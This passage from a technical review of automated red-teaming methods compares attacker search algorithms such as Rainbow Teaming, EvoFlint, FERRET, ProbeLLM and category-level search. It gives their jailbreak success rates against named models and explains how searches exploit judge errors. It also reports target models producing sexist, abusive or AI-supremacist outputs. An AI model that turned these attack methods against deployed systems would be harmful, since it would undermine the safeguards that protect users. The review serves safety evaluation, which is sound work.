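Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, training pushes the attacker to write the first prompt 1.5 times as often as the second. The method skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to prompts whose least likely words are too improbable.

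Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker, tried them on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and grouped the successful ones by similarity, counting each group as one distinct attack. They used Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained against several models, without retraining it.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
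| Curiosity | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet finds the most distinct attacks for a fixed number of queries. But its roughly 950 successes fall into 134 groups, about seven to a group, while nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's 75 successes were distinct. If its later successes had stayed as varied, Jailbreak-R1 would have reached 134 distinct attacks within about 1,800 queries. A tester who can easily run more queries might prefer Jailbreak-R1.

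Much of the lost variety had come from the naturalness factor, the term meant to keep the prompts readable, and replacing it helped more than the pairwise comparison did. In a separate test, the ordinary GFlowNet found 14 distinct attacks with the usual naturalness factor and 67 with the check on the least likely words in its place. Switching to pairs raised the count to 108, and skipping near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

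Success rates for curiosity vary too much between papers for one figure to represent them. The rate was 87% in Zhao and colleagues' main test, 69% in Beutel and colleagues', 37% in Kwon and colleagues', and zero against two of Lee and colleagues' five targets. The targets and judges differed, and each group was proposing a competing method, so it had less reason to tune curiosity than its own method. Zhao and colleagues found that curiosity's success rate fell sharply against better-defended models when they left its weights unchanged. That fits a reward whose novelty terms dominate once successes become rare.

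Zheng and colleagues tried to make such comparisons fairer by running five methods on the same training code, and DiveR-CT again beat curiosity. They also criticised how earlier papers had measured variety. Some had used the novelty scores calculated during training, but a prompt written early in a run has few earlier prompts to resemble, so its score is inflated. Others had counted gibberish as variety. Their RedRFT benchmark removes the gibberish and recalculates every score against the full history at the end of the run.

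CALM rewards novelty token by token instead of for whole prompts, and comparisons of the two kinds of reward have given conflicting results. RedRFT found them comparable. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found CALM far ahead of curiosity, with an average toxicity of 0.61 against 0.16 and half as much overlap in wording.

ToxiPrompt explores first, then exploits. Its first stage trains the attacker for novelty alone, without consulting the target, and paraphrases the best prompts. The second trains it to make such prompts draw more toxic responses. The method reached an average toxicity of 0.65 with a SelfBLEU of 0.03, better than all four of its baselines. However, the main comparison measures only variety of wording, which paraphrasing directly increases. Lee and Lee have shown that their prompts use different words, but an attacker can reword a single approach indefinitely, as the experiments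 with AdvGRPO showed.

Novelty rewards are also still hard to use with newer attackers. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an attacker based on Qwen3-8B became more effective with training, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both success and variety on unfamiliar goals, but in other runs training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker.

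*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains several attackers to produce specified types of attack and stores the results in an archive, so it relies less on a single balance between success and novelty. The method covered more types than ordinary reinforcement learning or a GFlowNet. Even a version that assigned types to attackers at random did better than one that kept the archive but didn't specify which type they should produce.

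## Dividing a search budget with archives and trees

Novelty rewards push an attacker away from prompts it has already tried, but they give the tester little control over where it goes next. Archives and search trees offer more control because they keep an organised record of what the search has tried, and that record determines the next query. The attacker is usually an ordinary language model following instructions, so it needs no extra training.

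### A grid with one prompt in each cell

The archive method comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. Evolutionary searches make new solutions by altering old ones and keep the best. Most end with a single best solution, but MAP-Elites ends with a grid that holds the best solution found for each cell. The user chooses the features that define the grid. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, alters it, and works out which cell the new version belongs in. It stores the new version if that cell is empty or if the new version scores higher than the solution already there. Because the algorithm compares solutions only within a cell, one very good solution can't displace those in other cells.

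Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. For safety testing, they used a ten-by-ten grid with risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one side and attack styles, such as slang and role play, along the other. Each cell held one prompt.

Suppose a prompt P occupies the cell for criminal planning through role play. One iteration might use it like this:

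1. The search draws P at random from the archive. It also draws a destination cell, say fraud with misspellings.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites P twice, first to make it about fraud and then to add misspellings. Call the result Q.
3. If Q shares too much wording with P, the search discards it.
4. The target responds to Q.
5. A judge model compares this response with the target's response to R, the prompt that already occupies the destination cell, and picks the more harmful one. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, because the order can sway it, and the majority verdict counts.
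6. If Q wins, it replaces R. P stays where it was.

The first step divides the budget by choosing a destination cell. It favours cells whose current prompts work badly, as scored by the safety classifier Llama Guard. At the paper's settings, the search picks a cell with a score of 0.5 about 55 times as often as one with a score of 0.9. MAP-Elites itself sorts each new solution into a cell after making it. Choosing the cell first avoids the need for a sorting program and keeps the mutator from neglecting whole categories. But Q's label is then only what the mutator was told to write, and nothing in the loop checks whether Q fits it.

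The comparison in the fifth step guards against the familiar problem of a search exploiting its scorer's mistakes. When the researchers replaced it with Llama Guard's score, the final prompts did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The scores also soon reached their maximum of 1, after which the archive almost stopped changing. Comparing responses avoids this limit because the judge can always prefer a more harmful one.

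### What Rainbow Teaming found

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The rates cover only the 100 prompts that remained in the archive after the search. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 candidates, and the wording filter discarded about 24% of them. The search therefore sent more than 24,000 queries to the target, or roughly 240 per cell.

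The method, which reuses old prompts across cells, did better than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that altered prompts only within their own cell. An attack that works for one kind of crime evidently needs little rewriting to work for another. This makes the search efficient, but it also suggests that many cells may contain the same weakness. Without the wording filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the overlap in wording nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search copied effective prompts from cell to cell.

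The prompts worked about half as often on other models as on the model the search had attacked, but the rate varied widely. Prompts found by attacking Llama 3 worked 82% of the time on Mistral 7B and 66% on GPT-4o, while those found by attacking Mistral 7B worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A tester who can't query the real target many times should therefore run the search on a well-defended substitute.

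Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, then tested it on the prompts from three others. The success rate of the attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability changed little. But when they repeated the whole search on the retrained model, the search found working prompts for 39% of the cells in the new archive. The fixed set of test prompts had made the model look almost invulnerable, even though the model had not been trained on them.

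According to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Categories chosen in advance

A grid drawn in advance covers only the categories its designers thought of. The ten-by-ten grid has no cell for the chatbot that gave out a real hospital's phone number as its own, or for a model that flatters its users or invents medical facts. The search directs every mutation towards a named cell, so it would expose such a failure only by accident. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed, and suggest that later versions might discover new ones automatically.

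Researchers who work with archives call the share of filled cells "coverage", which can be confused with what red-teamers want to know, the share of a model's failure modes they have found. Even a full grid doesn't measure that share, because ten cells may all hold versions of one failure mode while several others remain outside the grid.

Keeping one prompt per cell also loses information. If role play gets the target to help with two different kinds of fraud, the two prompts fall in the same cell and the archive discards one.

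*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed this second restriction. Its mutator writes 20 candidates per iteration, a small version of Llama Guard estimates the probability that each response is unsafe, and the archive keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Against Ministral-8B, the final archive held 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

Rainbow Teaming stores only 100 prompts by design, so this hundredfold difference is less impressive than it sounds. To compare variety, the researchers took only the highest-scoring prompt from each RainbowPlus cell, and these were about as varied in wording as Rainbow Teaming's. They didn't measure whether the other 10,300 or so prompts revealed anything new. RainbowPlus's success rate also depends on which prompts are counted. On one set of starting prompts, it succeeded against Ministral-8B 95.55% of the time counting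 only the best prompt in each cell and 87.39% counting every stored prompt, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming.

RainbowPlus also dropped the comparison that had protected Rainbow Teaming from exploiting its judge. It used one version of Llama Guard to guide the search and a larger version to measure the results, so a mistake they shared would look like a success. A judge from another model family would have been a better check.

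Dang and colleagues also tested RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 12 target models. Its average success rate was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best earlier method, and it took about a ninth of the time. Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, on which RainbowPlus had a success rate of 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Across the other 11 models, their average success rates differ by 0.3 percentage points. RainbowPlus did much worse than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two commercial models, with a success rate of 6.0% compared with 20.5%.

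Dang and colleagues acknowledge that RainbowPlus still has the main limit, because people must define the grid by hand. The experiments also started from prompts in existing datasets of harmful requests. Storing more prompts in a cell can reveal a second failure mode within it, but not a failure mode that falls outside the grid.

### Evolving plans for conversations

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) addressed half of the problem by removing the fixed list of attack styles. Its archive stores plans for conversations instead of single prompts. A plan has several phases, each with an objective and a turn limit, and the attacker model improvises the wording, so the same plan can serve many different requests.

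A language model produces new plans in four ways. It can revise a plan after reading a transcript of how it went, vary a plan freely, combine phases from two plans, or write one from scratch. After each round, another model notes what seems to work on the target and passes these observations on to the next round.

Each plan gets one score for the share of trials that end in a violation and another for the most severe response at any turn. Because of the severity score, the search can still select and build on a plan if the target partly complied before refusing.

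The archive still has six risk categories, but within each one it arranges plans by the distance between the embeddings of their descriptions. A new plan gets in if no stored plan in its category beats it on both distance from nearest neighbours and performance relative to those neighbours. This rule keeps good plans in sparsely filled regions and rejects further copies of popular ones.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests after five rounds of evolution. The best competitor was X-Teaming, which writes a new conversation plan for every request.

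| Target | EvoFlint | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% |

EvoFlint is a strong attacker, but the table doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the archive. The paper doesn't report how many attempts each system made per request, and an archive with several plans per category gives the attacker several chances to succeed at each request. X-Teaming had also finished only 94 of the 159 requests against Claude when the researchers stopped. GPT-4o judged every conversation, including those in which it was the target.

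The results by category are more useful to a developer than the totals. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint succeeded on 91% of requests about cybercrime, 9% of those about other illegal activity, and none of those about chemical and biological weapons. GPT-5.4 was weakest on cybercrime (88%) and misinformation (85%). The paper's claim that Claude perfectly defended against the chemical and biological requests is too strong. Five rounds of 15 new plans, with three trials each, come to only 225 conversations per category, and Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search or different starting plans might succeed more often.

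EvoFlint can therefore find new ways of attacking but not new kinds of harm. The six categories and the 159 requests come from HarmBench, and the first plans follow published attack patterns. Even a plan written from scratch begins with an assigned risk category. To loosen this restriction, a model could propose the categories too, as it does in searches over described types of request.

### New openings or longer conversations

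A tester who attacks through conversation also has to choose between trying a new opening and continuing an existing conversation. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate stages. (A 2024 extension of Rainbow Teaming has the same name.) In horizontal expansion, the attacker writes a new opening after seeing a sample of earlier ones, marked as successes or failures. In vertical expansion, it develops that opening into a three-turn conversation, choosing an attack strategy for each turn and sometimes adding images. *FERRET* also encourages the attacker to invent strategies, which it calls meta expansion, but reports no separate results for this.

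Two earlier methods each do roughly half of this. FLIRT learns better openings but stops after one turn, and GOAT holds conversations but doesn't learn from previous openings. The table gives results against Meta's Llama Maverick.

| Method | Learns new openings | Continues the conversation | Success rate | Average distance between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Yes | No | 12.8% | 0.266 |
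| FERRET, one turn | Yes | No | 13.7% | 0.275 |
| GOAT | No | Yes | 18.1% | 0.226 |
| FERRET | Yes | Yes | 21.7% | 0.252 |

Continuing the conversation raised FERRET's success rate by eight percentage points, from 13.7% to about 22%. But a three-turn conversation needs three queries to the target, so 300 queries allow either 100 conversations, with about 22 successes, or 300 openings, with about 41. By this rough count, a tester who only wants the most failures per query should keep trying new openings. Longer conversations can expose failures that no single prompt would, but the success rate doesn't show how often that happened.

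The choice of which earlier openings to show the attacker matters even more. With a random sample of successes and failures, the success rate was 21.7%. It rose to 33.0% when the attacker saw only successes, and fell to 16.2% when it saw only failures. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that choosing the sample well can significantly improve performance. But showing the attacker only its successes is pure exploitation, and attackers that learn only from success tend to produce a narrower range of attacks. The paper gives no measure of variety for this comparison, so the extra successes may repeat what had already worked.

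People trained on the safety policies checked some of the results. They found violations in 27.4% of 1,000 conversations, somewhat more than the automatic judge had. For single-turn attacks, they found violations in 15 of FERRET's 250 (6%) and 12 of FLIRT's 250 (4.8%). The paper presents this as confirmation that FERRET is better, but the difference is only three violations. Both rates are less than half of what the automatic judge had reported.

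FERRET gives every opening two more turns, no matter how the target responds. A more flexible search would spend more of its budget on promising openings and still leave some for the rest.

### Choosing the next branch

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a search that does this with an explicit formula. They start by defining what a search is worth. If it has found K failure modes, and n_k is the number of failure cases for mode k, its utility is

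U = Σ min(n_k, m), summed over the K modes.

The cap m is the number of cases a tester needs to understand a mode, and further cases add nothing. In the earlier example, one search finds 80 failures of one known kind, and the other finds two failures of each of two new kinds. If m is 3, the first search is worth 3 and the second is worth 4, but if m is 10, the first is worth 10 and the second is still worth 4. A tester who needs many examples of each mode should therefore exploit for longer.

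Nobody can maximise this utility directly, since the failure modes aren't known until the search is over. ProbeLLM instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. Each node in the tree is a question that the target has already answered. To extend the tree, a language model writes a new question based on an existing one, the target answers it, and the program records whether the answer was wrong.

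The search uses two trees, one for each way of writing the next question. The Macro tree is for exploring. The program groups the questions asked so far, shows the model a typical question from each group, and asks for a new question on a different topic. The Micro tree is for exploiting, so the model stays on the same topic and makes a small change to an existing question, such as swapping one name for another.

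At every fork, including the first choice between Macro and Micro, the program follows the branch with the highest score:

score = p̂ + β√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the branch, p̂ is the share of those visits that produced a failure, and N is the number of visits to the whole fork. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so the score is an optimistic estimate of the branch's true failure rate. The bonus halves when the number of visits to the branch quadruples, and grows slowly as the search visits the fork's other branches. The constant β sets the weight of the bonus.

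Suppose a search has visited a fork 100 times. It took branch A 40 times and branch B 5 times. The other 55 visits went to branches that score lower than both.

| | Failures | p̂ | √(ln N / n) | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 20 in 40 visits | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Branch B | 1 in 5 visits | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

With β at 1, the search visits B, because five visits are too few to rule out a high failure rate. With β at 0.2, it visits A, and the choice changes at a β of about 0.48. If β is 1 and B produces no more failures, the search returns to A after four more visits to B, when B's score has fallen to about 0.83.

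This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't optimise the utility that Huang and colleagues defined. Its p̂ counts failures regardless of mode. A branch that produces the same failure 50 times keeps a high score, although every case after the first m adds nothing to the utility. Only the Macro instruction to change the topic pushes the search towards new modes, and the rule will choose Macro less often if new topics produce fewer failures. The rule would match the utility more closely if it counted a failure towards p̂ only while its mode had fewer than m cases, but the program would then have to group failures during the search instead of afterwards.

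The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee that the search's average failure rate approaches the best one available. At the scale of the experiments, the guarantee barely constrains the search. For the first 100 visits, the formula it relies on limits a branch whose failure rate is 0.3 below the best to about 414 visits, which is more than the total. The guarantee also covers only the rate of failures, so a search that kept finding a single failure mode could satisfy it.

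### From wrong answers to failure modes

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They took starting questions from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model answered 100 new questions per benchmark, 500 in all. The share of wrong answers ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on language understanding to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on programming. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search was looking for questions the models would get wrong.

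The split between Macro and Micro ranged from 27% to 82% Macro in these tests and showed no consistent relation to the error rate. The paper presents this as support for adapting the split to each model, but it could equally mean that the split hardly matters. A run with a fixed half-and-half split would have helped decide between these explanations, but the analysis doesn't include one.

To turn wrong answers into failure modes, the researchers had GPT-5.2 describe each mistake, then embedded the description together with the question. Including the description helps group failures by how the model went wrong, rather than mostly by subject. A clustering program then found dense groups and set aside the failures that belonged to none. Finally, a language model described each group from a few typical failures and a few at its edge. Each edge failure came with a similar question that the target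 had answered correctly, which shows where the weakness stops.

| Target | Groups from existing benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouped them again, few groups contained failures from both. ProbeLLM had evidently reached questions that the benchmarks missed. But the number of groups probably overstates the number of failure modes. The clustering program groups dense clumps of similar failures, and Micro steps create such clumps by producing many small variations on one question. Two clumps could easily reflect the same weakness on two topics.

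Five annotators checked the groups by looking for one failure that the researchers had added from another group, and found it 93% of the time. This shows that the failures within a group resemble one another, although a group of variations on a single question would also pass the test. Many failures fitted no group. Among the five models for which the paper reports this, the share ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

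The annotators judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct. This is good for questions that a model wrote, but the remaining 6.4% matter more when the target rarely fails. If every faulty reference answer counted against the target, they would account for about a fifth of the errors at the lowest error rate, 31%.

### Why the answers have to be checkable

ProbeLLM has no list of categories to fill, so it is closer to an open search than the archives are. The tradeoff is that it asks only questions with a known right answer. The language model that writes a question can search the web and run Python code to establish the answer, so a judge only has to compare the target's response with it. In the human check, the annotators agreed with all of the judge's decisions.

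This requirement excludes most of the behaviour that red-teamers worry about, because no reference answer can settle whether a response encourages self-harm, gives real help to a fraudster or flatters someone into a bad decision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to open-ended responses with a carefully calibrated judge, but leave this for future work.

Such an extension would be risky because the selection rule counts every recorded failure as real. Like an attacker trained against a faulty judge, the search would move towards branches where the judge often raises false alarms. The bonus for uncertainty wouldn't help, since further visits would only reproduce the inflated failure rate. People would have to read some of the flagged responses during the search and correct the counts.

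## Searching for types of request instead of single prompts

ProbeLLM can choose its own topics because every question it uses has a known right answer. To do the same for open-ended behaviour, a search has to judge responses against written rules. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, built during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It looks for categories, plain descriptions that fit many different requests, such as requests in Chinese about family roles. Each category consists of short sentences called attributes. In this example, one attribute gives the language and the other gives the subject.

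The aim is to find failures that ordinary users will run into. Fixed test sets are poor at this because they hold only hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to bridge this gap by extrapolation. A search that optimises single prompts can find rare failures, but those failures may depend on exact wording that no user would type.

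Earlier work also described failures in words. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used a language model to find patterns in the mistakes of CLIP, which many image generators use to interpret text. They found 14 patterns, such as ignoring the difference between "a few" and "many", and each covered hundreds of inputs. Tong and colleagues collected the mistakes before describing them, whereas Rahn and colleagues search over the descriptions themselves.

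### Rare in testing, common in use

How many failures a category causes depends on how often people send such requests as well as on how often the target fails on them:

expected failures per day = messages per day × category's share of messages × failure rate within the category

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives real figures for the first two terms. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2,627 million messages a day. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, and 0.4% concerned games and role play. The failure rates in this table and the shares in its last two rows are made up.

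| Kind of request | Share of messages | Messages per day | Failure rate | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | 10% | 263 million | 1 in 1 million | 263 |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 10.5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10,500 |
| A narrow category | 1 in 10 million | 263 | 60% | 158 |
| One optimised prompt that nobody types | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Role play causes the most failures in use, although the target handles 99.9% of role-play requests well, while the prompt with the highest failure rate causes none. A test set of 1,000 messages drawn at random from this traffic would contain about four on games and role play, and would have a 0.4% chance of including one of the 10,500 daily failures.

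### Generating requests and scoring them

To get realistic requests, Rahn and colleagues started from 1.4 million first messages in public chat logs and similar datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message using ten attributes covering its content, tone, style and formatting. The researchers used these descriptions to train two models with 8 billion parameters each. The *category generator* writes categories like those in the data, and the *query generator* writes a request that fits a given category. For a category about red objects and spelling mistakes, the query generator might write a misspelled question about the price of a fire engine.

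The rules are 12 principles from Claude's constitution, a list Anthropic wrote for its models in 2023. They include not being sexist, not supporting illegal behaviour and not claiming to have a life history. For each principle, the researchers trained a *reward model* to score how badly an exchange violates it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote responses ranging from good to bad, and GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI model, repeatedly picked the worse of two exchanges. The reward model learned from these choices to give worse exchanges higher scores. If two scores differ by d, the estimated probability that the higher-scoring exchange is the worse one is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is about 73% when d is 1 and 95% when d is 3. The scores show which of two exchanges is worse, but no fixed score marks where a violation begins.

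A *filter model* scores how innocent each request is. Requests that score below a chosen threshold get the minimum reward, whatever the target answered. With a low threshold, the search tends to return requests that openly ask for bad behaviour. With a high one, it returns only requests from users who don't seem to want anything improper.

### Training the category generator

*Category-Level RL* trains the category generator by reinforcement learning. For each update, the generator writes eight pairs of categories. The query generator writes 16 requests for every category, the target answers them, and the reward model scores the answers. Each category's advantage is its score minus the score of the other category in its pair, so scores of 7 and 4 give advantages of +3 and −3. An update takes 256 queries to the target, so the experiments' budget of 102,400 queries allows 400 updates.

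During training, a category gets the score of its worst response. The final evaluation uses the average score of all 16 responses, but Rahn and colleagues found that training on the worst response led to higher averages than training on the average. Presumably a single bad response gives the generator a direction to search in when the average barely changes.

Attackers in earlier methods learned to write whatever wording the judge scored highly. In Category-Level RL, the reward changes only the category generator. The query generator stays as it was, so its requests still resemble those in the chat logs. Leaving it unchanged largely replaces the KL penalty that keeps other attackers close to their original behavior. When the researchers added a KL penalty to the category generator, training became unstable.

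### One category through two rounds

*Query-Category Iteration* searches without training anything. It keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far and alternates between two steps. In the exploitation step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the pool and writes five attributes that the requests share. In the exploration step, the search tries 240 new requests and updates the pool.

Suppose the principle is that the assistant shouldn't imply it has a life history. The search starts with one request from each of 240 random categories. The five worst exchanges happen to be three casual essays about holidays, a postcard and a wedding toast, all containing the target's supposed memories. Claude summarises the requests as concise requests for a short piece of writing about a celebration, in a casual style and of a specified length.

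In the first round, the search generates 40 requests that fit all five attributes. It generates another 40 using four attributes chosen at random each time, and does the same with three, two and one. The last 40 come from new random categories. The attributes don't specify a language, so some of the requests are in Chinese, and the four worst responses are to requests in Chinese for an essay on the Spring Festival. These four enter the pool, and Claude rewrites the category to include the language and the festival.

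The second round divides its 240 requests the same way. Requests that drop the length still produce childhood memories, but those that drop the casual style mostly produce factual essays, which don't enter the pool. The next summary will therefore keep the casual style and may drop the length. This example is invented, but Rahn and colleagues found a very similar category for Claude Sonnet 4, which often reminisced about growing up in China.

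Only 40 of the 240 requests in each round are unrelated to the current category, so most of the exploration step searches near known failures. A category cut down to a single attribute, such as being in Chinese, is still broad enough to reveal new failures. But Claude is told to ignore requests that don't fit the pattern when it writes the summary. If one of the 40 random requests exposed an entirely different failure, it would probably enter the pool as the only request of its kind and not influence the next category.

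Rahn and colleagues found that each search settles quickly on an area that depends heavily on its random start, so they run 15 searches in parallel and report the best category found. Much of the method's exploration comes from these separate starts. A tester looking for several failure modes should read all 15 final categories, since the best one may describe only one mode.

### What the searches gained

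The researchers compared both algorithms with random sampling, which draws categories from the untrained generator and keeps the best one. Each method could query the target 102,400 times, about as many queries as ChatGPT's users sent every three or four seconds in June 2025. The table shows the reward of the best category each method found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, averaged over three runs. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each principle has its own reward model.

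| Principle | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats to humanity or advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| No religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| No support for unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

The researchers tested all 12 principles on Llama and four of them on each of three other models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini. Both algorithms beat random sampling in all 24 combinations of model and principle. Category-Level RL scored highest in 19, and four of the five exceptions concerned religious discrimination. Query-Category Iteration improved faster, so it is the better choice for a tester with a small budget.

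The gains are large, but random sampling is easy to beat. To train the reward models, the researchers had already asked Claude to suggest categories likely to violate each principle. Testing those suggestions directly would have shown how much the search improves on a language model's guesses. The same reward models guided the searches and scored the results, so a category that scored well only because a reward model was wrong would still count as a success.

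The comparison left out the filter, so it doesn't support the claim that the algorithms efficiently discover realistic violations, although Rahn and colleagues cite the gains as evidence of this in a summary of the work. Without the filter, some winning categories were open requests for the violation. For abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini, the best category that Category-Level RL found was instructions to be rude and aggressive, and the model responded by insulting the user.

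The only evidence on innocent requests is a set of selected examples from searches that used the filter. The three Claude models among the seven targets appear only in these examples. When users asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of future technology, Llama often predicted that AI would rule or wipe out humanity. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended illegal contraband in lists of prison survival items. Claude Sonnet 4 filled lists of funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes. These are useful finds that few people would have thought to test for, but they don't show how much faster the filtered search finds such failures than random sampling does.

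### Stronger categories are narrower

Category-Level RL tends to make a category stronger by adding attributes, sometimes ten or more. The category for GPT-4.1-Mini specified Spanish swear words that the request should contain. Training does not change the query generator, but such a detailed category leaves little room for its requests to vary, and Rahn and colleagues saw the requests become more alike during training. Query-Category Iteration is limited to five attributes, so its categories are usually more general and less reliable.

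Adding attributes makes a category less realistic because fewer real messages fit it. If each attribute fitted one message in ten, independently of the others, a category with five attributes would cover one message in 100,000, or about 26,000 a day at ChatGPT's volume in June 2025. A category with ten would cover one message in 10 billion, or about one every four days. Real attributes often go together, as Chinese and the Spring Festival do, so the true shares would be higher, but they would still shrink with every attribute that excludes some of the remaining messages.

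The researchers measured the other side of this trade-off by replacing or removing attributes of a category. One category combined four attributes to describe Russian requests about the drawbacks of Paris, to which Claude 3.5 Haiku often responded by describing migrants as a problem. The researchers replaced each attribute in turn with five similar ones, and every replacement made that response less common. Removing attributes from the Spring Festival category likewise reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4 claimed to have a family. Such tests show developers which features of a request matter, which they can't learn from a single failing prompt. Rahn and colleagues suggest using the categories to revise a model's principles, generate training data or flag risky conversations, but have not tested these uses.

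A broader category can cause more failures than a narrow one even if its failure rate is lower. Suppose that removing the length requirement from the narrow category in the first table made it four times as common and halved its failure rate to 30%. It would then cover about 1,050 messages a day and cause 315 failures instead of 158. Neither algorithm accounts for a category's share of traffic, and the paper doesn't estimate shares for the categories it found. Testers could roughly estimate them by counting how many of the 1.4 million logged messages fit each category, though a category as rare as one in 10 million messages would probably have no matches.

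A search can also use attributes to find single prompts that still cause failures when reworded. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) took prompts from SURF, a simpler search over attributes, and rephrased each one 20 times, and the failure rates fell only slightly. That makes the failures more credible, but it doesn't show how often users send such requests.

### What the scores can miss

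An average can hide a severe failure. If 15 responses score −2 and one scores 12, the average is about −1.1, so the category ranks below one where every response scores a harmless 0. Query-Category Iteration's best category for abuse by GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 3.4, but its scores ranged from −3.7, for a sympathetic reply, to 8.7, for a torrent of abuse. Training on the worst response helps only if the failure appears among the 16 requests. The failure in the role-play row occurs once in 1,000 requests, so it would be absent from 98% of such samples, even though it causes the most failures in use.

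The search also counts as a violation whatever the reward model scores as one. For the Spring Festival essays, users asked for a casual style, and a first-person essay with invented memories is one reasonable way to write that. Such an essay breaks the principle only if the principle covers writing on a user's behalf, which its text doesn't make clear. People may need to settle such cases during the search. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) found that automated searches often exploited gaps in its written rubrics. Its first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and people corrected the rubrics over several rounds.

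The generators' training data also limits the search. About 85% of the messages come from two public collections of chat logs, and the researchers kept only the opening message of each conversation. The search is therefore unlikely to find failures that emerge after several turns or in uses that are rare in those logs.

The principles set a firmer limit, much as the grid does in Rainbow Teaming. Only violations of rules written beforehand count as successes, and none of the 12 principles forbids ordinary factual errors.

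## Agents that investigate a model by forming and testing hypotheses

People who test a chatbot by hand usually notice an odd answer, guess at its cause and ask something else to check the guess. Investigator agents are language models that search for failures in the same way. An investigator reads the response to its prompt and decides whether to follow it up or try something different, whereas a prompt generator writes a prompt and receives a score for it.

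Suppose a target praises a weak research plan whose author mentions a certain employer. The target might praise every plan, or only plans that mention that employer. To test this, an investigator can send the plan again without the employer's name. If the praise disappears, the name probably caused it. Otherwise, the investigator can look for another cause or move on. This kind of follow-up still exploits a known failure, but it can explain the failure instead of only producing more examples of it.

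### Working backwards from the response

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigators that do part of this job. Each one receives a description of a behaviour, or the exact text that the target should produce, and writes a single prompt to bring it about. Training takes three steps:

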